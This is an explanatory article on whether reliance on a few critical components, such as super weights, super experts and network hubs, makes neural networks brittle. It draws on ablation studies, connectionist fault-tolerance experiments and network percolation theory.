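# Concentration of function in a few components and the brittleness of neural networks

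## What the claim says and what it assumes

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as labeling photographs or continuing a text. Some trained networks depend heavily on a very small share of their weights, or on a few larger components made of weights. This is called concentration, or centralization. The claim is that concentration makes networks brittle, meaning that a little damage in the wrong place causes a large or sudden loss of performance.

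In the extreme case, a network can depend on a single weight. Apple's *The Super Weight* reports that Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, has one "super weight" without which it cannot produce meaningful text, although removing thousands of other unusually large weights does only marginal harm. By contrast, an older expectation was that losing one unit should have little effect if the network uses a distributed representation, in which each item of knowledge involves many units and each unit takes part in many items. A thesis footnote on the website Seeing With Sound draws the usual contrast with a network in which one neuron alone recognizes your grandmother, so removing that neuron makes the network fail at the task.

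### The parts that can fail

A weight is the strength of one connection. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Neurons working side by side form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. A component is any part that someone can remove or alter separately, from one weight up to a whole layer.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains step by step. The model turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a long list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of blocks, and converts the result into a prediction of the next token. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel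 and move information between token positions. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately and contains the neurons. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) estimates that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's weights. Some models replace the single feed-forward layer with many alternative ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Experts are components too, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* attributes a pivotal role to a very small number of them.

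Heads and feed-forward layers do not overwrite what came before. Each reads a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the state of the stream at one position after block $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \sum_{c} \Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting list of numbers and $\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$ is whatever component $c$ of block $\ell'$ adds.

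Removing one term from this sum leaves the earlier terms unchanged, which is a reason to expect mild losses. But every later component reads the sum, and Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer writes stays there unless another layer actively deletes it. Removing an early component that writes something very large can therefore disturb everything after it.

### Removing a part and measuring the loss

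Researchers measure how much a network depends on a component by ablating it. They cancel the component's contribution, leave everything else alone, and compare performance before and after. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of inputs.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters. Suppose an attention head adds roughly 5 to one coordinate of the stream on every input, and training has tuned the later layers to that value. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with a 0, which never occurred there in training, while mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes only the small variation between inputs. The psychologist Richard Gregory made a similar point about brain injuries in an interview for Web of Stories. Removing a part from a radio may make it howl, but that does not mean the part's function was to suppress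 howling. The remaining parts work differently because their surroundings have changed.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate "deletion", the loss of information about the input, from "spoofing", the harm that a misleading replacement value does downstream. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm and compared it with the standard methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to somebody (the answer is John). For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zeros did and 33.0% of the damage that the mean did. Since the best constant also carries no information about the input, most of the measured harm from zeroing a typical component on this task came from the replacement value, not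 from the lost information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a practical consequence, a stripped-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well under zero ablation.

Pruning is permanent ablation done to make a network smaller. Engineers remove the components whose absence they expect to matter least. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* describes the aim as dropping some of the weights while trying to preserve performance. When a network still works after heavy pruning, we therefore learn that its least important parts are dispensable, but nothing about the most important ones, because the engineers deliberately kept them.

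For language models the usual yardstick of damage is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

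A claim that a network is brittle is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, because the same damage can look severe in perplexity and much milder in accuracy. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the known super weights of OLMo-7B, an openly available model. Its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, about as bad as guessing evenly among 42,000 tokens. Yet its accuracy on a set of four-option questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where guessing would score about 25%. Their explanation is that a model can still pick the least improbable of four fixed answers after damage that ruins its free writing. In the smaller OLMo-1B, performance collapsed on both measures.

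### Damaged parts, altered inputs and the shape of the loss

People call networks brittle for two seemingly unrelated reasons: sensitivity to damaged components and sensitivity to altered inputs. If the network is a function $f(x; \theta)$ of input $x$ and weights $\theta$, damaging components changes $\theta$, or some value computed along the way, while $x$ stays the same. Altering the input changes $x$ and leaves the network intact, as when a few altered pixels make an image classifier give the wrong label. The claim about concentration concerns damage to components, so evidence about altered inputs does not directly bear on it.

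Brittleness to the loss of neurons is easy to confuse with brittleness to adversarial inputs. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes experiments that masked neurons step by step in two models that take both images and text. LLaVA collapsed at step 5 and InstructBLIP at about step 1,200. The paper notes that this fits earlier findings on jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safety training, which succeeded against LLaVA 89% of the time and against InstructBLIP 33% of the time. The two weaknesses may be related, but two models could rank the same way on both by chance, and a jailbreak doesn't disable any neurons.

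Performance may also decline in different ways as the damage grows. It may fall roughly in proportion to the damage, or it may hold up for a while and then collapse. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a small example of collapse in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while setting chosen neurons to zero. With one neuron masked, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. With two masked, the probability was 0.46, and "Paris" was still the top answer. With three masked, it was 0.000005, and "Paris" had dropped to rank 30,698. Similarly, InstructBLIP's descriptions of images got steadily worse over some 1,100 steps, with only modest increases in perplexity, before its output turned to gibberish.

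A cliff can result from backups as well as from concentration. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its preparatory activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side could restore the other, so the serious failure came only with the loss of both. The Paris figures alone fit either explanation. The third neuron may have been the one that mattered, or the three may have covered for one another. Qin and colleagues favor the second explanation and attribute the collapse to the joint loss.

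### The argument and where it can break

Spelled out, the reasoning from concentration to brittleness has four premises:

1. Some networks depend disproportionately on a few components.
2. Those components hold knowledge.
3. Nothing else can take over their work.
4. The faults that occur in practice reach them.

Therefore, greater concentration brings greater brittleness.

A blog post from the company Ceramic, *Language Models Are Getting Harder to Kill*, briefly covers most of this. It suggests that as experts specialize, a piece of knowledge may no longer be stored in several places, and one expert, or even one weight inside it, may become critical. The post presents this as a best guess and explains that testing it properly would take training runs too expensive for a blog.

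Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that certain networks have a vulnerable spot. The conclusion that more concentration goes with more brittleness requires comparing networks that differ in concentration but are otherwise alike, since a highly concentrated network might also differ in size, training data or spare capacity.

One premise can be false while the others hold. In a hypothetical network where each of ten thousand neurons holds one fact that no other neuron holds, the network has knowledge, no neuron has a substitute, and any fault that disables a neuron destroys a fact. But nothing is concentrated, because each loss removes only one ten-thousandth of the total. Real image classifiers resemble this network in one respect. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that most of their neurons have little impact on accuracy when removed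 one at a time.

The premise about knowledge can fail because a component can be necessary without storing anything. An appliance stops when its fuse is removed, for example, though the fuse stores nothing. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip in an early Atari console, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether three video games would still start. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some transistors stopped only a single game, but none of them contains a game. They carry out simple operations, such as pieces of an addition, so it would be wrong to infer that a transistor stores Donkey Kong because the game won't start without it. Llama's super weight is somewhat like a fuse. According to Apple, the large internal signal it sets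 off keeps the same size and position whatever the prompt, so that signal cannot carry information about the prompt.

The idea that particular neurons hold knowledge has a separate source, which *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) identifies as Dai and colleagues' hypothesis that a transformer stores factual knowledge in its feed-forward neurons. The argument doesn't strictly need this premise, because a machine will fail if a common fault can blow a fuse it cannot run without, whether or not the fuse stores anything. But the premise does affect how the damage can be repaired. Any fuse of the right rating will get the machine running again, whereas a network that has lost facts has to relearn them.

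Hu and colleagues note that when attention heads are ablated, later components partly compensate without any retraining, to a degree that varies from input to input. The premise that nothing else can take over fails in such cases, so a head that contributes heavily to the intact network's output may still be partly replaceable.

Ablation measures the loss that remains after any such compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of this self-repair, therefore measures both how far each layer's own output pushes the model toward its answer and how far the answer moves when the layer is removed. If concentration means a large effect under ablation, immediate compensation has already proved insufficient, and the open question is whether retraining could restore the function. If it means a large contribution in the intact network, the premise needs separate evidence.

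Brittleness also depends on the type of fault. Suppose a component is critical and irreplaceable, like the super weight in Llama-7B. A fault that zeroes one random weight has about a one in seven billion chance of hitting it. Deleting a random tenth of all the weights has a one in ten chance of hitting it, but also removes many other weights. An attacker who can edit the weights and knows the component's coordinates will hit it every time. Apple lists the super weight coordinates for Llama-7B and several other openly available models.

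## Concentrated, distributed and redundant storage

People have expected neural networks to survive the loss of a few parts for two reasons. The first is an analogy with brains, which lose neurons without obvious harm and which artificial networks loosely imitate. *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks* (Segee, 1992) describes this inference as widespread and calls it "simply not true". The second is an argument about storage that offers a mechanism for surviving such losses. It comes from connectionism, a research program that models thinking with networks of simple units.

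### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts distributed representations with local ones, in which each entity has its own unit, such as a neuron that alone recognizes your grandmother.

Their main case for distributed codes is efficiency. Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot on a plane, using units that are either on or off. A local code cuts the plane into small separate zones and gives each zone a unit. The number of positions it can distinguish along a line then grows only with the square root of the number of units. Coarse coding uses large overlapping zones instead. A dot switches on every unit whose zone contains it, and the pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. With $n$ zones of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, the accuracy $a$ follows

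$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code $2^5 = 32$ times as accurate. (This works only while dots are sparse. If many crowd together, each zone contains several and the pattern no longer tells them apart.)

Losing a unit from the local code leaves a blind spot, whereas if the coarse code loses a unit, other units still respond to a dot in the same place, and nearby positions only become a little harder to distinguish.

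*The Appeal of PDP*, a chapter of the same book, calls this gentle decline graceful degradation and illustrates it with a network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Each of four sight units connects to all four smell units and moves each one 0.25 of the way from 0 to its correct value of 1 or −1. If one sight unit is lost, the smell units reach only 0.75 in magnitude, but all of them still have the right sign. By the same arithmetic, they reach 0.5 after two losses and 0.25 after three.

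A network that uses distributed codes can still have critical parts. Hinton and colleagues expect a large system to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with a distributed code inside each module. Such a system could lose a whole kind of content if it lost a module, even though losing one unit would do little harm.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words, then tested it with units removed. The network had 30 units for letters in particular positions, 20 units in the middle and 30 units for fragments of meaning. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, or 1.4%. A local network with one middle unit per word would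 lose one of the 20 words completely, and fail 5% of the time if the tests covered all words equally.

The distributed network therefore did better than spreading out the same damage would explain. This is partly because its meaning units also influence one another, which tends to pull a slightly wrong pattern back to a familiar one. Sometimes that familiar pattern is the wrong one, and 83 of the 140 errors were exactly the meaning of another word.

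The same network coped much worse with widespread damage. Random noise on every connection to the middle units cut its performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining then raised performance much faster than the original training had from the same level. Performance improved even on words left out of the retraining, because every connection had helped to store every word and retraining removed some of the noise from all the connections. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found that researchers have simulated damage by removing units or connections, adding noise, or scaling weights. A network that degrades gracefully under one of these kinds of damage may not do so under another.

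### A margin made of a hundred contributions

The rose network adds up equal contributions. To see the effect of concentration, suppose a larger network's margin in favor of the right answer is 1, the sum of contributions $c_i$ from 100 components. In the even case, each component contributes 0.01. In the concentrated case, one component contributes 0.9 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.1 equally.

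A simple measure of how many components really carry the load is the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

The effective number is $1/(100 \times 0.01^2) = 100$ in the even case. In the concentrated case, the sum of squares is $0.81 + 99 \times (0.1/99)^2 \approx 0.8101$, so the effective number is about 1.2.

Now remove one component at random. Each is equally likely to go, so the average loss is the total margin divided by 100, however unequal the shares are. The variance of the loss does depend on the shares. For $n$ components with a total margin of 1, it is

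$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which is zero when the shares are equal and grows as the effective number falls.

| | Even | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of components | 100 | about 1.2 |
| Average loss from one random removal | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of that loss | 0 | about 0.09 |
| Worst loss from one removal | 0.01 | 0.9 |

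Concentration therefore leaves the average damage unchanged but makes the outcome more variable. In 99 cases out of 100, the concentrated network loses less than the even one, about 0.001 instead of 0.01. In the remaining case, the large component fails and the network loses nearly everything. This component resembles a hub in a graph, a node with unusually many connections. Average damage from random faults is no reason to prefer the even network here, but the worst case and the risk of an attack are.

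Most networks have to choose an answer, though, and a choice has a threshold. Suppose the answer is reliable only while the margin is at least 0.5. The even network then survives the loss of any 50 components and fails at the 51st. The concentrated network fails if and only if it loses the large component, because the others together contribute only 0.1. Removing ten random components never makes the even network fail, but it gives the concentrated one a 10% chance of failing. Removing sixty always makes the even network fail, but the concentrated one still has a 40% chance of surviving. Which network is more brittle therefore depends on the amount of damage, and for a single answer, only the even network fails abruptly at a predictable amount.

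Questions have different margins, so as an evenly spread network is damaged, it would get the narrowly decided ones wrong first, and its accuracy across many questions could fall gradually. If a concentrated network relies on the same large component for every question, it fails on all of them when that component is lost.

The example also assumes that contributions add up, and in real networks they often don't. If one component passes its result to another and both must work, removing either eliminates the whole margin of 1, so the two separate losses sum to 2. If two components back each other up, removing either alone leaves the margin unchanged and removing both eliminates it, so the separate losses sum to 0. In such cases the average loss from one removal is no longer a fixed share of the total.

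Contributions can also partly cancel. If one component adds 10 and another subtracts 9, the margin is 1, but losing the first leaves −9, which is far worse than a margin of 0. The effective number fails here too, since it is $1/181$, less than one component. Finally, a faulty component may still produce output. Clay and Sequin (1991) point out in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs* that the failure of a hidden neuron (one between input and output) can cause errors much larger than the loss of its contribution.

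### Why a distributed code may have no spare parts

A component is redundant if something else can do its work when it is gone. A distributed code doesn't by itself provide redundancy. The rose network tolerates the loss of a sight unit because the remaining three quarters of the input is still enough, not because another unit takes over. Whether it is enough depends on how much else the same connections have to store.

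*The Appeal of PDP* shows that the same four sight units can store a second association, the sight and smell of a steak, if we add the two sets of connection strengths. The two sight patterns are uncorrelated, so when the network receives one, the effects of the other cancel out exactly. But this cancellation depends on all four units, and if we remove one, some of the steak's smell pattern appears in the response to the rose.

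We can work out how bad the leak gets. With $n$ sight units and $s$ uncorrelated associations, losing one unit weakens the correct response by $1/n$, and each of the other $s-1$ associations can leak by another $1/n$. In the worst case, the strength of a smell unit in the right direction is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1}{n} - \frac{s-1}{n} = 1 - \frac{s}{n}$$

With four sight units, this is 0.75 for one association, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for four. Four units can hold at most four uncorrelated patterns. The code is equally distributed in every case, since every connection helps to store every association. Only the spare capacity changes. When none is left, losing one unit can leave part of the answer undetermined.

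Hinton and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for a simplified version of their word network. Each middle unit responds to a set of words and sends input to every fragment of meaning that occurs in any of them. A fragment switches on only if every active middle unit sends it input. This keeps out wrong fragments, but it means that one missing connection can switch off a right one. Let $p$ be the share of words whose meaning includes a given fragment, $w$ the number of words in each unit's set and $u$ the number of middle units active for a word. The chance that a wrong fragment slips through is

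$$f = \left(1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right)^u$$

For $p = 0.01$, $w = 20$ and $u = 10$, this is about one in 40 million. If we lower the threshold so that a fragment needs input from only nine of the ten units, the network can still work if one connection is missing. By the same reasoning, the chance of a wrong fragment then rises to about one in 800,000. This is still tiny, but it is almost fifty times higher, and a network with a smaller margin for error might not tolerate the increase. Hinton and colleagues suggest adding more middle units to compensate.

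The modern version of this crowding is superposition, in which a network represents more features (such as words or concepts) than it has dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied it in a toy model trained to compress a long list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original. The model represents each feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, so any further features must overlap and interfere with others. When many features share the space, the typical interference, measured as squared overlap, shrinks only in proportion to $1/m$.

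Training strongly favors crowding features in this way, because a language model must represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of openly available models they examined.

If a network stores 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions and spreads each feature evenly over all of them, deleting one dimension removes 1/4,000 of every feature's squared length. That is only 0.025% per feature, but the total across all features is equivalent to losing 12.5 of them. If each dimension held just one feature, the network would have only 4,000 features and would lose exactly one. Superposition therefore makes the loss per feature much smaller but the total loss larger. The network may make no extra errors if the margins are wide, but many features could fail a little more often if interference has already used up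 most of the margins.

This is a calculation, not an ablation result. Liu and colleagues found that, under strong superposition, error falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, but they compared toy models trained at different widths. Removing one dimension from a model trained with 4,000 is different from training a model with 3,999, because the first model's features were arranged to fit all 4,000.

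### How many failures a network can survive

Theorists have tried to turn such reasoning into guarantees. The simplest one follows directly from the size of the weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, where each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and no weight from a neuron to the final output is larger than $w_{\max}$. Silencing $k$ neurons can then change the output by at most $k\,w_{\max}$. If the intact network's error is at most $\varepsilon'$ and the user can accept an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the network survives the loss of any $k$ neurons as long as

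$$k \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_{\max}}$$

A network with 0.1 of slack and no weight above 0.01 survives any ten failures. If one weight is as large as 0.2, the formula can't guarantee that the network survives even one failure, however many other neurons it has. There is also no guarantee if the network is only just accurate enough before any failures, because it then has no slack.

Additional layers make the guarantee much weaker. An error in an early layer reaches every neuron in the next, and each of them can pass it on. If each layer has $N$ neurons and $K$ is the steepest slope of the function inside a neuron, then an error that crosses $L$ further layers can grow to

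$$k\,w_{\max}\,(K N w_{\max})^L$$

With 100 neurons per layer, weights of up to 0.1 and a slope of 1, each extra layer makes the possible error ten times larger. This estimate is very pessimistic for typical faults, since it assumes that all errors push in the same direction and that every weight is as large as the largest.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, studied what happens when a small random set of neurons fails. They proved a bound on the resulting error and showed how to use it to compare network designs and to build a regularizer, a training penalty that improves fault tolerance. Their proof relies on an idealization in which neighboring neurons in a layer are similar, a form of redundancy because a lost neuron has near-duplicates beside it. The bound is informative for networks that fit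 this idealization and face random failures, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider characteristic of neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware. It is much less informative for a network with one critical neuron unlike any of its neighbors, or for one facing an attacker who chooses which neurons fail.

### Damage experiments on small networks

Experiments in the early 1990s gave reasons to doubt that adding enough units automatically makes a neural network more fault tolerant. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) summarizes the reasoning behind this idea, which is that spare capacity creates redundancy when a problem needs less than the network's full computing capacity.

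Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, trained small networks to compute the sine of a number and then set each weight to zero in turn. In a network with 180 weights, removing any one of several weights raised the typical error by at least 0.707. This is the typical size of the sine wave, so the damaged network did no better than one that always outputs zero. Several weights could not each account for the whole output if their contributions were positive and simply added up, so these weights must have depended on one another or canceled one another out.

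They then trained a second network from the same starting weights, but deleted the least useful neuron after every 500 passes through the data. It ended up with 62 weights and was no less tolerant of failures than the full-sized network. The pruning had mostly removed small weights, and nearly every weight that remained had a close counterpart in the larger network. The larger network could do without its 118 extra weights, but they had not been acting as backups for the important ones.

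This test is harsh in one respect, because a network that must output an exact number lacks the threshold that lets a classifier absorb small errors. But in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, Emmerson and Damper (1993) used a pattern-recognition task and also found that, contrary to their initial hypothesis, adding hidden units did not significantly improve tolerance. They did see some graceful degradation, and networks with hidden layers were considerably more tolerant than a network without any, even when the latter had more adjustable weights.

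A likely reason is that ordinary training rewards a network for doing its task with all its parts working, so it doesn't favor a backup that only becomes useful after a fault. Extra capacity makes backups possible, but training may leave that capacity idle or use it for something else.

The effect of damage also depends on the kind of fault. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci studied a network that computes each output by adding up a fixed number of stored weights. Greater generalization, which in this design means adding up more weights for each output, made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at an extreme value. This is consistent with the additive design, because each weight contributes less to an output when more are added together, but a stuck weight interferes with more outputs.

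Later work supported the general verdict. Segee and Carter (1994), in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, concluded that such networks do not inherently tolerate the loss of processing elements. Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that they cannot be considered intrinsically tolerant even of several common and simple faults. These networks were tiny by modern standards, so the results don't show how fragile a large language model is, but they do refute the general claim that a network will degrade gracefully just because it is a neural network or has many weights.

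Small networks were not necessarily fragile. Segee's dissertation found that radial basis function networks, whose units typically respond most strongly to inputs near a center, were much more fault tolerant than standard multilayer networks. This counts against the view that more distributed networks are always more robust, because radial basis units are more local than standard ones. Well-chosen starting weights also improved tolerance, as did training with random temporary faults, a method similar to dropout, which switches off random units during training. In the radial basis networks that Segee trained with such faults, losing any single weight either made no difference or slightly improved performance.

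## Random failure and targeted removal in networks with hubs

In the calculation with 100 contributions, the concentrated network usually survived a random loss but failed when it lost its one large component. Network science, the study of graphs made of nodes and links, has a similar result about hubs, and discussions of hubs in neural networks draw on it. The original result concerns whether the remaining nodes can still reach one another, not whether they can perform a task.

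In a star network with 100 leaves, the center is linked to every leaf and there are no other links. If we remove a leaf, the other 100 nodes stay connected, but removing the center isolates every leaf. A random removal has a 1 in 101 chance of hitting the center, while someone who targets the node with the most links removes it first.

Extra links can protect a star. In *Optimization of Robustness of Complex Networks*, Paul, Tanizawa and colleagues start with a star of six leaves and add links among the leaves until no single removal can split the network, which doubles the number of links from 6 to 12. They therefore ask how to arrange a fixed number of links so that a network withstands both random and targeted losses.

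### When a large network falls apart

A large network can lose a few outlying nodes without much harm, so the question is whether it keeps a connected core, one cluster containing a sizable share of all the nodes. Suppose we follow a random link to a node and then continue along that node's other links. Let $k$ be a node's number of links, called its degree, and let angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. A random link is $k$ times as likely to lead to a node of degree $k$ as to a node of degree 1, and once we are there, $k-1$ links lead onward. The average number of onward links is therefore

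$$\frac{\langle k(k-1)\rangle}{\langle k\rangle} = \kappa - 1, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}$$

If this number is above 1, each step reaches more nodes than the last and the cluster keeps growing. A connected core therefore exists when $\kappa$, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree, is above 2. Albert and Barabási, in *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, credit the proof to Molloy and Reed. The proof applies to graphs that are random except for the number of links each node has.

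Now remove a random share $f$ of the nodes. Each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability $1-f$, so the core lasts as long as $(1-f)(\kappa_0-1)$ is above 1, where $\kappa_0$ is the ratio before any removal. The core disappears at the percolation threshold

$$f_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa_0 - 1}$$

Hubs raise this threshold because the formula squares the degrees. A node with 100 links adds 10,000 to the sum of squares, as much as 2,500 nodes with two links each.

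The table applies the formulas of Paul and colleagues to three very large, randomly wired networks. All three average four links per node.

| Links per node | $\kappa_0$ | Random losses that destroy the core | Targeted losses that destroy the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes have 4 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| 99% have 3, 1% have 103 | about 29 | 96% | 33% |
| 99% have 2, 1% have 202 | 103 | 99% | 1% |

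The network without hubs has the same threshold for random failure and targeted removal, because an attacker can do no better than removing nodes at random. The other two networks have hubs, but only one breaks when the hubs are removed. In the one that survives, each ordinary node has three links, and enough of these run between ordinary nodes to hold the core together. To break this network, an attacker also has to remove almost a third of the ordinary nodes.

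Many real networks have hubs of widely varying sizes. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with $k$ links falls off as $k^{-\gamma}$, at least among the well-connected nodes. This distribution is heavy-tailed, so nodes with very many links are rare but not negligible. Albert and Barabási report an exponent $\gamma$ of 2.1 for the links pointing to pages in a sample of 325,729 web pages, so pages with ten times as many incoming links were about 126 times rarer. When $\gamma$ is below 3, the mean squared degree grows without limit as the network gets larger, and the share of nodes that must fail at random to break the network apart approaches 100%. The same networks are vulnerable to the removal of their largest hubs.

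Paul and colleagues looked for the best compromise between the random and targeted thresholds by maximizing their sum. For a million nodes averaging three links, the sum could be at most 1.5, and the best ordinary scale-free network reached about 1.04. Their best design had one hub, with about 24,000 links by their formula, while every other node had nearly the same small number. This network gets close to the maximum because the other nodes stay connected to one another when the hub is removed.

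The random threshold calculated for such a network can be misleading, however. If 60% of the nodes fail at random, there is a 60% chance that the hub is one of them, and the network then breaks up because the threshold for the rest is only 50%. Molloy and Reed's proof also assumes that no node has more than $N^{1/4}$ links in a network of $N$ nodes, which is about 32 links for a million nodes. For the star, $\kappa_0$ is 50.5, so the formula gives a threshold of 98%, but losing half the nodes at random destroys the star about half the time.

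### The placement of hubs

Two networks can have the same distribution of links and still differ in how easily they break. A common way to build a scale-free network is preferential attachment, in which nodes join one by one and tend to link to nodes that already have many links. The oldest nodes become the largest hubs and link closely to one another. The newest nodes have the fewest links and tend to depend directly on those hubs.

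Zhang, Small and Judd (2013), in *Exactly scale-free scale-free networks*, compared networks of 2,000 nodes grown by preferential attachment with networks sampled evenly from all the connected graphs that have a similar distribution of links. They removed the most connected nodes first and counted the removals needed to collapse the main cluster. When every node had at least two links, the evenly sampled networks survived about ten times as many removals. They conclude that the fragility of scale-free networks comes from where preferential attachment puts the hubs, not from the heavy-tailed distribution itself. They also cite research on the Internet, whose core is a mesh of high-capacity routers with few connections each.

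A heavy tail can still make a network fragile. The networks in the table are randomly wired, with no preferential attachment, and one of them breaks after losing 1% of its nodes. But we can't judge how fragile a network is only from how many connections each node has. We also need to know what the hubs connect to and whether the other nodes have routes that avoid them.

### Networks that compute

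Researchers can test how losing nodes affects a network's function in a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each node is a neuron that represents one bit of a pattern, and a positive connection between two neurons pushes them toward the same value. Given a noisy version of a stored pattern, the network updates its neurons repeatedly until, ideally, it recovers the original.

In a standard Hopfield network, every neuron connects to every other. Rodrigues, Barbosa and Costa, in *On the Importance of Hubs in Hopfield Complex Neuronal Networks under Attack*, kept only some of the connections among 800 neurons, chosen either at random or by preferential attachment. Recall fell most when they removed the hubs of the preferential-attachment network, largest first. Removing neurons at random reduced recall about equally in both kinds of network. So far, this agrees with the graph result.

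However, removing a hub also removes many connections. When Rodrigues and colleagues deleted the same number of connections at random, recall was worse than after removing the hubs. Their explanation is that losing a hub mainly affects the one bit it represents, while scattered deletions affect many bits. Here the neuron with the most connections matters no more to the output than any other, because every bit counts equally.

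The scoring may exaggerate the difference. A neuron with no connections keeps its starting value, and the starting pattern was the stored pattern with 10% noise. If the noise flipped bits, 90% of the isolated neurons would still match the stored pattern and 10% would not, giving an overlap of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. This equals the study's cutoff for recall, so isolating a neuron did little in itself to lower measured recall.

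Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, found hubs more important for passing on a signal. They simulated 1,000 neurons that communicate in brief pulses called spikes and are connected by preferential attachment. They stimulated 20 neurons for 25 milliseconds and measured the whole population's response. Separately, they measured coherence, which is how strongly the neurons' combined activity forms a regular rhythm when only random noise drives them.

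They then removed the most connected 7.5% of the excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire). As controls, they removed either the same number of random excitatory neurons or the same number of random connections.

| Removed | Peak response (spikes per second) | Time to peak | Peak coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50 | about 50 ms | about 20 |
| Random neurons | slightly lower | similar | about 17 |
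| Random connections | about 38 | slightly longer | about 13 |
| Hubs | about 10 | about 100 ms | about 11 |

Most of the drop in coherence seems to come from the number of lost connections. Removing hubs lowered the score by about 9 points, and removing the same number of connections at random lowered it by about 7. The hubs themselves mattered much more for the response to a signal. Removing them cut the peak by about 40 spikes per second, compared with 12 for random connections. If Jagdev and colleagues had only compared hubs with random neurons, they could not have separated the effect of losing connections from the effect of losing the hubs themselves.

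Their experiments also show that the hubs improved the network's response. A randomly wired network with about as many connections peaked at only about 12 spikes per second, roughly 100 milliseconds after the stimulus began. Losing the hubs therefore left the first network performing about as well as one that never had large hubs. It was more brittle in the sense that it had more performance to lose. They did not report removing the most connected neurons from the randomly wired network, so we can't compare how the two would decline under the same attack.

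### Hubs in simulated and human brains

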